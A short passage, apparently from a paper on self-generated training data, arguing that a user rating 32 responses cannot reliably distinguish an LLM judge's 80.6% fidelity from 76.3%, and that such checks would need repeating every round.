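A user might be willing to rate 32 responses to check the judge. That would be enough to recognize a judge that is right only half the time, but not to tell a fidelity of 80.6% from one of 76.3%. In the label-flipping experiment, the higher fidelity led to a small gain and the lower one to a loss of six points. The user would also have to repeat the check during training, because the first round can improve the answers while the judge is already getting worse. If the user has to rate new responses after every round, they keep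 supplying the labels that self-generated data was supposed to make unnecessary.
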